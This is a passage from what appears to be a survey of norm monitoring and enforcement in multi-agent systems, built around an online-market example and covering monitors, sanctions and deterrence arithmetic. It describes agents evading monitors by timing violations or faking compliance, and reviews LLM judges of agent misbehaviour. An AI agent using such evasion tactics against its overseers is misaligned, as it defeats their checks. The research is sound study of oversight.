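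An end point lets a monitor decide whether a duty or a prohibition was kept or broken. Without a deadline, a seller's duty to ship a parcel requires only that the seller ship it eventually. Even after ten years with no parcel, the seller could still ship tomorrow, so no finite trace can prove that the seller broke the rule. With a prohibition such as "never pass on the address", the monitor can detect a breach after one leak, but no finite trace can prove that the seller will keep the rule forever.

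| Rule for order 17 | When the monitor can find it kept | When it can find it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ship eventually | at shipment | never |
| Ship before the deadline | at shipment | at the deadline |
| Never pass on the address | never | at a leak |
| Do not pass on the address before the order closes | when the order closes | at a leak |

Hashmi and colleagues draw the same distinction between obligations to achieve something, whose violation a monitor can assert only after a deadline, and obligations to maintain something, which need no deadline. The email contract requires the provider to restore the service after an outage but sets no time limit, so the system cannot record a breach of that duty. Instead, the charge for each period of downtime gives the provider a reason to restore the service.

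A monitor can never give a final verdict on a rule for the whole market such as "every paid order is eventually shipped", because the sellers could still ship everything outstanding, or a new buyer could pay tomorrow and receive nothing. With a three-day limit on each order, the monitor can detect a breach, but it can never confirm that the rule was kept while the market stays open. This is a good reason to monitor each order separately, especially if the operator wants to reward sellers.

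Some versions of temporal logic avoid the third verdict by treating a finite trace as a complete run. A monitor using one of them would report that the seller had breached "eventually shipped" as soon as the buyer paid, because the trace did not yet contain a shipment. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) rejects these versions for monitoring because a monitor receives only the beginning of a longer run.

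"Undecided" here means only that later events could settle whether the rule was kept. The definition assumes the trace is accurate, so it does not help when a shipping notice goes missing.

Ordinary temporal logic also counts steps rather than hours, so the market has to supply the "expired" event. Bauer and colleagues developed a second version with clocks, but its monitors are harder to build. Among the tools in Dastani and colleagues' survey of norm monitoring, the event-calculus monitor ComMon works with real deadlines directly.

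### Separating the violation from the sanction

The languages described so far specify when a seller has broken a rule, but not what should happen next. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues designed a programming language that covers both. An organisation program in this language lists the initial facts, the effects of each action, and two sets of rules. "Counts-as" rules classify facts as violations, and sanction rules attach consequences to violations.

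In their example, a passenger on a railway platform without a ticket commits a violation, and a sanction rule turns that violation into a fine of 10 euros. Boarding the train without a ticket produces a special mark that the program never allows to hold, so the passenger cannot board. In the market, the rules might be:

| Kind of rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Counts-as | the three days are up and order 17 has not shipped | the seller is late |
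| Counts-as | the address goes to anyone but the carrier while order 17 is open | blocking mark |
| Sanction | the seller is late | the seller owes a fine |

When an agent acts, the program works out the new facts and applies the counts-as rules. If these rules produce the blocking mark, the action cannot take place. Otherwise the program applies the sanction rules and adds their results to the facts. The operator can therefore adjust the fine without changing the definition of lateness, or change one mark to block an act instead of punishing it.

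The program recalculates violations from the current facts after every action, so it keeps no record of past violations unless the designer adds them as facts. If a passenger buys a ticket on the platform, the violation disappears but the fine remains. The facts form a set, so a second identical fine would add nothing. An operator that wants to punish repeat offenders would have to number the fines or keep a count.

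The language has a logic for proving properties of a program before it runs. For the railway station, Dastani and colleagues prove that a passenger without a ticket cannot enter the platform and then board. An operator could similarly prove that late sellers are always fined, but not that the fine will make them punctual.

The 2008 design assumes a closed system in which the program can observe every action, and it leaves deadlines to future work. Its rules run only when an agent acts, so a deadline that passed while no agent in the market was acting would have no effect. The market would need a clock agent whose action makes "the three days are up" true.

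### Rules that cost too much to check

A precise rule over visible events can still be impractical to check. Bauer and colleagues translate a formula into a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. In the worst case, the number of states grows like 2^(2^n), where n is the length of the formula. That expression equals 256 when n is 3 and more than four billion when n is 5.

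Practical rules rarely come near this limit, though long formulas that nest many conditions about time can. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a standard collection of software requirements, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Their software also avoids part of the growth by working out combinations of states only as events arrive. The shipping rule needs three states. A million open orders would require a million small monitors, but their total size grows only in proportion to the number of orders.

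Another way to save effort is to accept a less exact verdict. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), computing the exact three-valued verdict is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known. The paper's alternative definition takes only polynomial time. Concurrency makes the exact problem much harder. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) considers runs in which the order of some independent events does not matter. The size of its monitors is "non-elementary", meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials limits its growth.

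A rule can also contain a condition that is hard to compute. Dastani and colleagues distinguish this problem from a lack of observations in their survey. Suppose the market required a seller to send its parcels by the cheapest delivery route. Even if the operator could see the whole route, it might have to solve a difficult optimisation problem to judge it. A maximum delivery cost per parcel would be a cruder rule, but the monitor could check it with one comparison.

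### Rules that need judgement

These languages can express the rule "no misleading claim before the sale closes", but a machine cannot check whether a seller has obeyed it unless some observer first reports which claims were misleading.

The operator could replace the word with facts a program can check. It might forbid a listing that gives a weight more than 5% above the carrier's measurement, or that describes a returned item as new. Such checks are predictable, and a seller can test its own listings against them. But they miss any deception the operator did not foresee, such as a photograph that hides a crack.

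*trajectory-judge* (2026) measured this weakness on 400 traces of agents using software tools. A checker with eight fixed rules raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it missed every fault of two kinds because none of its rules covered the required order of tools or the agent's final reply. An added rule about order caught all 50 ordering faults, again without false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed. Agents may depart from a prescribed order without doing anything wrong, so a rule that makes no errors on prepared examples can still be too strict in use.

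Alternatively, a trusted observer can judge whether the rule was kept. Modgil and colleagues allow this observer to be a person or a website, and a language model could also serve. It could, for example, read a listing and report whether it was misleading, while the ordinary monitor handled deadlines and passed violations on for sanction.

### Language models as judges

If a language model is the judge, the operator can leave the rule in plain English and apply it to cases nobody anticipated. However, the same rule and the same trace are no longer guaranteed to produce the same verdict. Recent measurements suggest that the resulting errors are large enough to matter for sanctions.

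*PROBE* (2026) tested whether agents that use tools complied with written policies. For four policies that needed judgement, two of its authors labelled cases by hand and compared 207 of them with a language model's verdicts. The model flagged violations in 159 cases (77%), while the humans found them in 20%. Judged against the human labels, the model missed only 4 violations, but 121 of its flags were wrong, which means it flagged 73% of the compliant cases. On one policy classed as critical, every flag was wrong. The sample is small and the labellers were not independent of the project, but a market could not fine sellers on the basis of verdicts like these.

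Other judges do better, especially on concrete questions. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 cases involving coding agents. Three language models agreed strongly with the annotators on whether an agent had read certain files, damaged its working environment or exhausted its resources. The models struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through a long log. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified 9% to 24% of traces from agents operating phones. One systematic weakness was mistaking a screen that looked right for a completed task.

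These results favour giving the judge as little to do as possible. A timer and a carrier's scan can show whether order 17 shipped on time, so a model doesn't need to read the whole log for that. The model should receive only the disputed claim and the facts needed to assess it.

The wording of the rule can also affect the verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges the same traces with differently worded safety policies. They also repeated each original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording. Rewrites that three annotators certified as having the same meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive change was moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the start. An operator who moved the exception for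 carriers to the top of the address rule might therefore change some verdicts by accident.

The judges did respond to real changes in the rules. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. They conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but their own figures show a much greater response to the meaningful ones. It is more troubling that between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts involved cases where the original human labels were unambiguous.

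Weng and colleagues used small models as the four main judges because large ones are often too slow and expensive to check agents at scale. Rewrites that kept the same meaning caused no extra changes in the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, although 31% of the verdicts it did change involved clear cases. A better judge may therefore solve much of the wording problem, but the operator would have to pay for it on every listing it checks.

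An operator could also borrow the third verdict, "undecided", from temporal logic. It could put each claim to the judge several times, rewording the rule each time, and send the case to a person if the verdicts differed. This would catch unstable verdicts, but not a judge that consistently reads a rule too strictly, as the one in *PROBE* seems to have done. Finding that kind of error takes a sample of human verdicts for each rule. *PROBE* suggests using measured error rates to correct the rewards in training, where mistakes can average out over many runs. That correction would not refund a seller fined for an honest listing, so the operator would still need a way to review individual cases.

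## What can an enforcer do when it cannot see everything?

Suppose seller A ships order 17 on time, but the "shipped" event never reaches the monitor. By default, MaNEA treats an unobserved event as one that did not happen, so the enforcer fines A. For the same reason, it rewards a seller who leaks an address if the leak is not recorded.

Losing even a small share of records matters in a large market. If sellers ship 9,800 of 10,000 orders on time and 1% of shipping records go missing, the enforcer fines 98 honest sellers along with the 200 that never shipped, so about a third of its fines are mistaken.

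### When two traces look the same

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes a monitor by listing, for each run of the system, all the runs that would fit the monitor's observations. An ideal monitor leaves only the run that took place, while a partial monitor leaves at least two runs that look the same. For example, if the market's monitor receives only messages on the market's own servers, a run in which a seller leaks an address over a private channel looks the same as one in which the seller leaks nothing.

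The monitor reports a violation if every run on the list breaks the norm, and compliance if every run keeps it. Otherwise it does not decide. This resembles the "undecided" verdict of Bauer and colleagues, except that the uncertainty is about the past rather than the future, so waiting may not resolve it.

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor correct if its list of possible runs always includes the run that took place. A correct monitor never reports a violation that did not happen, because it reports one only when every run on its list breaks the norm. MaNEA is not correct in this sense when records can go missing. If it receives no "shipped" event, it rules out every run in which the seller shipped, whereas a correct monitor would leave open whether A had broken the norm.

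To be sufficient for a norm, a monitor must also detect every violation. A correct monitor does so exactly when no run that breaks the norm looks the same to the monitor as a run that complies. Checking this is as hard as computing the exact three-valued verdict (PSPACE-complete), but a designer can do it before the system starts, when speed matters less. In an open market, the bigger problem is that the check needs a model of everything the agents might do.

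### Adding monitors

Two monitors that are insufficient separately can be sufficient together. Suppose the market requires a seller to either ship a paid order or refund the buyer, but not both. The carrier reports shipments and the bank reports refunds.

| What the seller did | Carrier's report | Bank's report | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped only | shipment | no refund | kept |
| Refunded only | no shipment | refund | kept |
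| Both | shipment | refund | broken |
| Neither | no shipment | no refund | broken |

With the carrier's report alone, the monitor cannot separate the first case from the third, or the second from the fourth. With the bank's report alone, it cannot separate other pairs. With both reports, it can separate all four cases. Bulling and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, and define the combined monitor as keeping only the runs compatible with both sets of observations. With n monitors that each return one yes-or-no result, the operator can separate at most 2^n groups of runs.

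Combining monitors works only if each one is correct. If a seller ships but the carrier loses the scan, the combined monitor will place the seller in the bottom row and report a breach.

Monitors also cost money, which the framework of Bulling and colleagues leaves out. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, examines which monitors to buy on a fixed budget. Each monitor has a price, and each norm has a value equal to the harm a violation would do. The aim is to maximize the total value of the norms covered. Trying every combination takes on the order of 2^(2M) steps for M monitors, because each can observe the state before an action, the state after it, both or neither. That is about a million steps for 10 monitors and a trillion for 20.

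Their best practical method first lists, for each norm, the sets of monitors that could detect a violation. It then repeatedly picks the norm with the highest ratio of value to the cost of the monitors still needed. Suppose a payment feed costs 4, a carrier feed 6 and a refund feed 2. The shipping rule is worth 30 and needs the payment and carrier feeds, so its ratio is 30/10 = 3. A refund rule worth 12 needs the payment and refund feeds, so its ratio is 12/6 = 2. The method covers the shipping rule first. The refund rule then needs only the refund feed, so its ratio rises to 12/2 = 6.

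Krzisch and colleagues tested this method on eight planning domains, including one in which agents drive between cities and must not drive drunk. It handled almost 300 norms in under a second, while exhaustive search became impractical at a fairly small number. On problems small enough to solve exactly, it came closer to the best solution in almost every domain than a simpler version that ignored shared monitors. Both versions did better than choosing the monitors that were partly relevant to the most norms.

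The tests assumed that the monitors could always observe the result of an action, which made the problem easier. Krzisch and colleagues also assume that the sanction is large enough to prevent any violation the monitors can detect. Sellers that discover which norms the budget does not cover can break them freely. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) reports similar results for a monitor that chooses which sensors to deploy. The monitor detected more violations than other practical methods, and slightly fewer than optimal methods that are too slow for large problems.

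### Sharing observations

An operator may have enough monitors but be unable to combine all their data. Testerink (2017), in *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, points out that a central monitor is a single point of failure, can scale poorly, and may not be allowed to collect sensitive data.

In *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, Testerink, Dastani and Meyer instead connect local monitors in a network. Each monitor passes its observations to its neighbours, which pass them on, one link per time step. A fact therefore takes as many time steps to reach a monitor as there are links on the shortest path from a monitor that observes the fact directly. In their example, a car on a motorway's priority lane must leave the lane or have a permit before traffic becomes dense. One monitor observes the lane, another the permits and a third the traffic, so none of them can detect a violation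 alone.

Suppose the monitor for the market's shipping rule detects deadlines immediately but receives carriers' scans two steps late. If a carrier scans a parcel just before the deadline, the scan won't have reached the monitor when the deadline passes. The monitor therefore waits two more steps before reporting a breach, whereas MaNEA would already have fined the seller. Testerink and colleagues prove that if every fact relevant to a norm eventually reaches the monitor, the monitor detects every violation, with a delay no longer than the slowest fact's. If a fact has no path to the monitor, the monitor may never detect some violations.

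The guarantee depends on every message arriving on schedule, so it covers late records but not lost ones. Sharing is also a problem for the address rule, because the monitors might circulate the address they are supposed to protect. Testerink suggests processing sensitive data locally and sharing only what the data rules allow. A monitor on the market's mail server could report that a seller had sent an address to someone other than a carrier, without including the address.

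### Weakening the norm to fit the monitor

If better monitoring is too expensive, the operator can enforce a weaker norm that the existing monitor can check without error. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit and a camera that can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. If cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, the police can safely fine only those going at 80. They miss the cars going at 70, but never fine a driver who kept to the limit.

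To do this for any norm, Alechina and colleagues replace each of its conditions with one of two approximations. The inner approximation is true only when the observations guarantee the original condition. The outer approximation is true whenever the observations leave the original condition possible. The following choices ensure that nobody who complied with the original norm violates the new one:

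| Part of the norm | In an obligation | In a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | inner | inner |
| Required or forbidden act | outer | inner |
| Deadline | inner | outer |

The shipping rule is simple enough to approximate by hand. Suppose the buyer of order 17 pays at noon on Monday, so the seller must ship the goods by noon on Thursday. The monitor reliably detects the payment and the carrier's scans, but a scan does not show whether the box contains the goods, and the monitor's clock shows only the date.

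1. The monitor can observe the payment exactly, so the activation stays the same.
2. The required act is shipping the goods. A scan is compatible with a full box or an empty one, while the absence of a scan rules out a shipment. The outer approximation is therefore "the carrier has scanned a parcel".
3. The deadline is noon on Thursday. When the date is Thursday, noon may or may not have passed. Only on Friday does the date guarantee that it has, so the inner approximation is "it is Friday or later".

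The new norm requires the carrier to scan a parcel before Friday.

| What the seller does | Original norm | New norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ships the goods on Wednesday | kept | kept |
| Ships the goods at 3 p.m. on Thursday | broken | kept |
| Sends an empty box on Wednesday | broken | kept |
| Sends nothing | broken | broken |

With the outer approximation of the deadline, the monitor would report a breach as soon as Thursday began, when the seller still had 12 hours to ship. The address rule needs the opposite choice. If an order closes at noon on Thursday, the monitor must stop enforcing the prohibition when Thursday begins, because a message sent that day might be legal.

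Alechina and colleagues prove that this construction is optimal. Any other norm of the same form that the monitor can judge, and that never flags a compliant agent, also misses every violation that this one misses. The computation needed to find the approximation can grow exponentially with the size of the norms, and they show that under a standard assumption in cryptography no method can avoid this in general. They report no experiments, so it remains unknown how many violations such approximations miss in practice.

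The method assumes that the monitor's observations, though limited, are accurate. If the carrier's scans can go missing, the absence of a scan no longer rules out a shipment. The outer approximation of "the goods have shipped" is then always true, so no seller can violate the new norm. An operator with unreliable records therefore has to choose between never enforcing the shipping rule and fining some sellers by mistake. Most operators would probably accept a small chance of mistaken fines and provide a way to appeal.

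Publishing the new norm also has a drawback. Alechina and colleagues want norm-aware agents to know which norms are really in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But a seller that knows the monitor checks only for a scan can send an empty box undetected.

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) object that markets such as eBay and Amazon cannot change trading law to match what they can observe. This is true, but a market could leave the law in place and apply its own automatic fines only to the breaches it can establish.

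### Inferring actions from their effects

Criado and Such infer unseen actions from the evidence around them, without changing the norms or the monitors. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. A robot must not move into an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step.

At the start, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. A camera records robot 1 moving from a to b. The other two robots also move, but no camera covers their corridors. In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from e to a in the first step. Robot 1 was still in a when that step began, so the monitor has identified a violation that no camera recorded.

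Robot 2's corridors led only to a and e, both occupied. The monitor cannot tell which one the robot entered, but either move broke the norm. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation, as opposed to an identified one.

An enforcer can use either of two algorithms to infer the actions it did not see. The full version lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the states before and after, and accepts only the actions that appear in all of them. The number of combinations can grow exponentially. The approximate version considers each agent separately and accepts an action if it is the only one that agent could have taken. It runs in polynomial time but can miss actions that can only be inferred by considering several agents together.

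Criado and Such simulated 2 to 250 robots in 3 to 500 offices, with random movements. They ran the simulation 100 times, for 100 steps each time. The table compares the approximate algorithm with a monitor that uses only what the cameras record.

| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected by cameras alone | Identified with inference | Discovered in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
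| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Inference helped most when the robots had few routes to choose from. With the minimum number of corridors, and cameras on a random share of them, inference raised detection from 51% to 98%. With a corridor between every pair of offices, it raised detection only from 42% to 56%, including discovered violations.

The full algorithm was practical only with a few agents. In small versions of the office simulation, it did about as well as the approximate algorithm. It had a clearer advantage in experiments where Criado and Such generated the actions and norms at random and some actions depended on others. With up to five agents and a 40% chance of observing each action, the full algorithm detected 56% of violations, compared with 45% for the approximate one and 32% for a monitor without inference.

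Some of the discovered violations would be poor grounds for a fine. For example, Robot 2 had to move, and both of its possible moves were forbidden. Criado and Such acknowledge that their method does not determine who is responsible, and suggest that such cases can reveal badly designed norms. They add that an agent may also have put itself in a position where it could not avoid breaking a rule.

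In the market, the enforcer could use inference to correct some of the errors caused by lost records. If the carrier's "shipped" scan for order 17 is missing but its "delivered" scan arrives on the third day, the seller must have shipped in time. If the "delivered" scan arrives on the sixth day, the seller shipped, but possibly too late. Leaks are harder to trace. If another firm writes to the buyer's address, the seller or the carrier may have passed it on, or the firm may already have had it.

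The method requires a complete list of possible actions with their conditions and effects. It also assumes that actions have predictable results and that only the agents' actions change the state. If a technician carried robot 3 into office a, the monitor would wrongly infer that the robot had moved there itself. In an open market, outside developers can add behaviour that is missing from the operator's list, and each omission could lead to a false accusation.

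### Choosing whom to watch

Sometimes the monitor could observe any agent, but not all of them at once. In that case, Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, propose predicting what each agent could do next and watching those most likely to do something relevant to a norm. They rank each agent by multiplying two fractions:

rank = (actions certain to matter / possible actions) × (actions that might matter / possible actions).

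An action matters if it would violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation. The two fractions differ when the monitor cannot determine which norms currently apply.

They illustrate the ranking with three users of a file-sharing system, who must not open a file that someone else has open. User 1 can only start a session, so the monitor can assume that action without watching. User 2 has file 1 open and can upload, download or close it, none of which is relevant to the norm, so its rank is 0. User 3 can end its session, open file 1 or open file 2. One of these would break the norm, which gives a rank of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If the monitor can watch only one user, it watches user 3 and detects the violation when user 3 opens file 1.

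Criado and Such compared this ranking with watching agents at random. In one experiment, up to 100 simulated agents chose among up to 20 actions under randomly generated norms. The other used more than 2,900 real rules from US patient-confidentiality laws. Simulated doctors received requests for patient data and randomly either checked the law or sent the data immediately. The table gives the percentage of violations detected.

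| Agents watched | General simulation, random | General simulation, ranked | Confidentiality, random | Confidentiality, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 26% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 52% | 76% | 80% | 95% |

In the general simulation, ranking doubled detection when the monitor could watch only 20% of the agents. Detection stayed low even when it could watch 80%, probably because the monitor must also establish that a norm applied. If it misses one agent's action, it may not be able to tell whether another agent's action was forbidden.

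These gains may not carry over to agents that adapt. The simulated agents chose at random and did not react to being watched. A seller that could work out the ranking might wait until its rank was low before breaking a rule. It could not do this if the operator picked sellers at random. The operator could reserve part of its capacity for random checks, but it would then detect fewer violations by sellers that do not adapt. Criado and Such also let the monitor give more weight to agents with a record of violations, which would make waiting for a low rank less useful.

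Selective watching works better for prohibitions than for obligations. One observed message can prove that a seller leaked an address. But Criado and Such's monitor can report a broken obligation only if it has established what every agent did in that step, and otherwise it returns "unknown". It would rarely meet that condition for the shipping rule in a large market, although the operator could relax the condition by checking only the seller that owes the parcel.

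If a seller leaks the address over a channel the monitor cannot observe, no ranking helps, and the operator has to rely on reports from other agents.

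## How large must a sanction or reward be?

An enforcer that misses some violations can still deter them if its fines are large enough to make up for the ones it misses. How large the fines must be depends on how much an agent gains by breaking the rule, how often the enforcer catches violations, and how often it punishes agents that did nothing wrong.

### When compliance pays

Suppose an agent gains g by violating a norm. The enforcer imposes a sanction s with probability p after a violation, and by mistake with probability q after compliance. When it imposes no sanction, it gives the agent a reward r, as MaNEA does. The agent is risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of losing 100 is as bad for it as a certain loss of 10.

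Compared with complying in a system that has no enforcement, the agent's average results are:

- if it complies: (1 − q)r − qs
- if it violates: g + (1 − p)r − ps

Complying is at least as good as violating when

(p − q)(s + r) ≥ g.

The sum s + r is the agent's stake, since an agent that incurs the sanction loses s and also misses the reward.

The seller of order 17 saves 30 by not shipping. If the detection probability p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the stake must be at least 30/(0.6 − 0.1) = 60. If p halves to 0.3, the stake must be at least 30/(0.3 − 0.1) = 150, which is two and a half times as large.

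If q is as high as p, no stake is large enough, because shipping does not reduce the seller's chance of a fine. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre make the same point informally in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*: a system that sanctions without reason takes away its norms' power to motivate.

Some norm-aware agents make this kind of calculation themselves. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design by Fagundes and colleagues in which an agent weights the loss from a sanction by the chance of detection before deciding whether to comply. Testing is needed to find out whether other agents behave as the formula assumes.

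### What mistakes cost honest agents

The condition concerns only the difference between complying and violating, so an operator can satisfy it and still make the market unattractive to honest sellers. With a fine of 55 and a reward of 5, the stake is 60, which is just enough when p is 0.6 and q is 0.1. An honest seller pays the fine on one order in ten and receives the reward on the other nine, so it loses an average of 1 per order (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 55 = −1). If it normally earns less than 1 per order, it is better off leaving the market.

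Larger fines make this worse. With a fine of 100 and the same reward, an honest seller loses 5.5 per order. The table shows the problem at different detection probabilities, with q fixed at 0.1 and no reward.

| Detection probability | Smallest sufficient fine | Average loss of an honest seller per order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 15 |
| 0.15 | 600 | 60 |
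| 0.1 | none | – |

Dishonest sellers may stay when honest ones leave. Suppose one seller has learned to hide its violations, so that they are detected with probability 0.3, while the average is 0.6. With a fine of 55 and a reward of 5, it gains 30 + 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 55 = 17 per order by not shipping. Fines set for the average seller could therefore increase the share of sellers that are good at hiding violations.

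Reducing q lowers both the fine needed and the amount honest sellers lose. If the operator eliminated mistaken fines and kept p at 0.6, a fine of 50 would be enough and honest sellers would lose nothing. An appeal procedure that reliably refunds mistaken fines has the same effect as a lower q, as long as sellers that broke the rule cannot use it too.

### Fewer checks and larger fines

The condition is a version of an older idea from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders then need no special motives, only different costs and benefits from other people. This assumption suits software agents because an enforcer cannot inspect their motives.

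If offenders weigh penalties by their probability, the state can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing those it catches more severely. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance has the same expected cost of $1,000, but the state spends less on detection. They conclude that the fine for risk-neutral offenders should be as high as possible, possibly the offender's entire wealth.

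Whether this works in the market depends on how the operator saves money. If it checks a random half of the orders, p and q both fall by half, to 0.3 and 0.05, and the necessary fine doubles to 120. An honest seller still loses 6 per order on average. But if the operator checks every order with a cheaper and less reliable monitor, p may fall to 0.3 while q stays at 0.1. The necessary fine then rises to 150 and an honest seller's average loss to 15 per order. Random checks are therefore a much better way to save money than a less reliable monitor.

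Even with random checks, honest sellers can be fined by mistake, and these fines are rarer but larger. Polinsky and Shavell find that if people dislike risk, the best fine is usually below the maximum, because the risk of a very high fine itself makes them worse off. This risk would probably hurt a small seller with a few orders a week more than a large one, whose mistaken fines average out.

Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the probability of conviction deters more offences than raising the punishment. Mistaken sanctions could be one reason, even if agents are risk-neutral. Suppose violators are fined with probability p = 0.6 and compliant agents with probability q = 0.1. Raising the fine by a tenth then increases the incentive to comply by 10%, while raising p by a tenth increases it by 12%. If p is 0.3 and q is unchanged, raising p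 by a tenth increases the incentive by 15%.

Polinsky and Shavell base the fine on the harm an offence does, not on what the offender gains. In the simplest case, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected, the fine is $4,000. People then commit the offence only if they gain more from it than others lose.

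Basing the fine on the buyer's loss is practical for a market operator, which cannot see what each seller would save by not shipping but may have a fair idea of what a missing parcel costs a buyer. If that cost is 50, and the operator divides by p − q = 0.5 to allow for mistaken fines, the fine is 100. A seller with shipping costs of 30 will ship. A seller whose costs have unexpectedly risen to 80 will pay the fine instead, and the operator has to decide whether that is acceptable.

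### Fines, ratings and removal

The calculations so far treat a sanction as a sum of money, but the enforcer has other options. De Lima, Nardin and Sichman, in *Gavel*, present a software framework for choosing among sanctions, based on a classification that Nardin and other colleagues had developed. It describes each sanction along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Purpose | punishment, reward, enablement, guidance, incapacitation |
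| Issuer | formal, informal |
| Locus | directed at oneself, directed at others |
| Mode | direct, indirect |
| Polarity | positive, negative |
| Discernability | noticeable, unnoticeable |

In this classification, "sanction" includes rewards. A fine from the market's operator is a formal, direct and noticeable punishment. A buyer's warning to other buyers is informal and indirect, and the seller may never learn of it. Incapacitation, such as removing the seller from the market, protects buyers even if the seller learns nothing.

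Material sanctions, such as fines, are useful because the operator sets their size, but the operator can't impose a fine larger than it can collect. If a seller has left a deposit of 40 and the necessary stake is 60, the operator must offer the other 20 as a reward or ask for a larger deposit. A seller with 20 paid orders outstanding needs a deposit that covers 20 fines. Otherwise, it can take all the payments and abandon the deposit.

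Reputational sanctions, such as a lower public rating, reduce a seller's future orders. The operator does not control the size of the reduction, because buyers decide how much weight to give the rating. A seller that would lose eight orders, each worth a profit of 10, faces a loss of 80, while a seller that plans to leave tomorrow faces no loss.

Mistaken verdicts can greatly weaken even the threat of removal from the market, because a seller that will probably be removed soon anyway has less to lose. Suppose a seller earns 5 per order, receives orders for as long as it stays, and is removed by the operator after a single adverse verdict. If q is 0.1, even an honest seller lasts only ten orders on average, so its place in the market is worth 50. Failing to ship one order raises its risk of removal from 10% to 60%, an expected loss of 25. It saves 30 by not shipping, so cheating pays.

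The operator can fix this by waiting for more evidence. If it removes sellers with at least five adverse verdicts in ten orders, and errors are independent, it removes 83% of sellers that never ship and 0.2% of those that always do. The independence assumption matters because a seller whose carrier regularly loses scans would collect mistaken verdicts much faster. The operator also needs some control over identities, or removed sellers will rejoin under other names.

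Gavel lets an enforcing agent choose between such sanctions case by case. In its demonstration, agents contribute to a common pool, and some of them either punish those that contribute nothing or gossip about them to others. Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off. One strategy compares the offender's reputation with a random number, so that the worse the reputation, the more likely the offender is to be punished rather than gossiped about. De Lima and colleagues also include a Controller, which records whether each sanction worked, and a Legislator, which can change the norms and sanctions in response.

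A sanction can depend on the circumstances as well as the offender's history. Yan and colleagues designed a language in which sanctions have their own conditions, separate from those of the norm. In their example, an agent called Alice must pay a fine if she misses a three-second deadline, unless she has an emergency. A second agent, Bob, must then collect the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system. A market could use such conditions to exempt sellers during a carriers' strike, so that fewer would be fined for bad luck.

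### Paying agents to comply

In the deterrence condition, a reward counts as much as a fine of the same size, so the operator could replace the fine of 60 with a reward of 60 without changing the seller's incentive to ship. The operator would then pay instead of the seller. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, it would pay an average of 54 for each shipped order. It would also pay an average of 24 for each unshipped order, because 40% of violations go undetected.

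Polinsky and Shavell point out that nobody pays a penalty if it applies only to people who break a rule, everyone complies, and the authority makes no mistakes. A reward for complying, by contrast, costs the most when everyone complies.

Small rewards can still compensate honest agents for mistaken fines. With a fine of 54 and a reward of 6, an honest seller pays 5.4 per order in mistaken fines and receives 5.4 in rewards. The seller breaks even, and so does the operator if all sellers comply. When p is 0.3, breaking even requires a fine of 135 and a reward of 15. In general, the reward that makes honest agents break even is q times the necessary stake.

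Rewards also encourage activity whose only purpose is to collect them. If the operator paid 60 for each compliant order, a seller could place an order with itself, ship a parcel to its own address for 30 and collect 54 on average. Fines offer no such profit, and neither would a reward of 6, which does not cover the cost of shipping.

Both fines and rewards encourage agents to fake compliance, because they depend on what the monitor records rather than on what the agent did. Suppose a seller can send an empty box for 8, which saves it 22 compared with shipping the goods. The carrier's scan looks normal, so the enforcer discovers the fraud only when a buyer complains successfully, which lowers p to 0.2. With q still at 0.1, deterring empty boxes would take a stake of 22/(0.2 − 0.1) = 220, although 60 is enough to deter sellers from sending nothing. If an operator sets its fine with only missing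 parcels in mind, sellers may therefore switch to sending empty boxes. Improving the evidence, for instance by comparing the parcel's weight with the listing, would usually be better than raising every fine to 220.

### When a fine becomes a price

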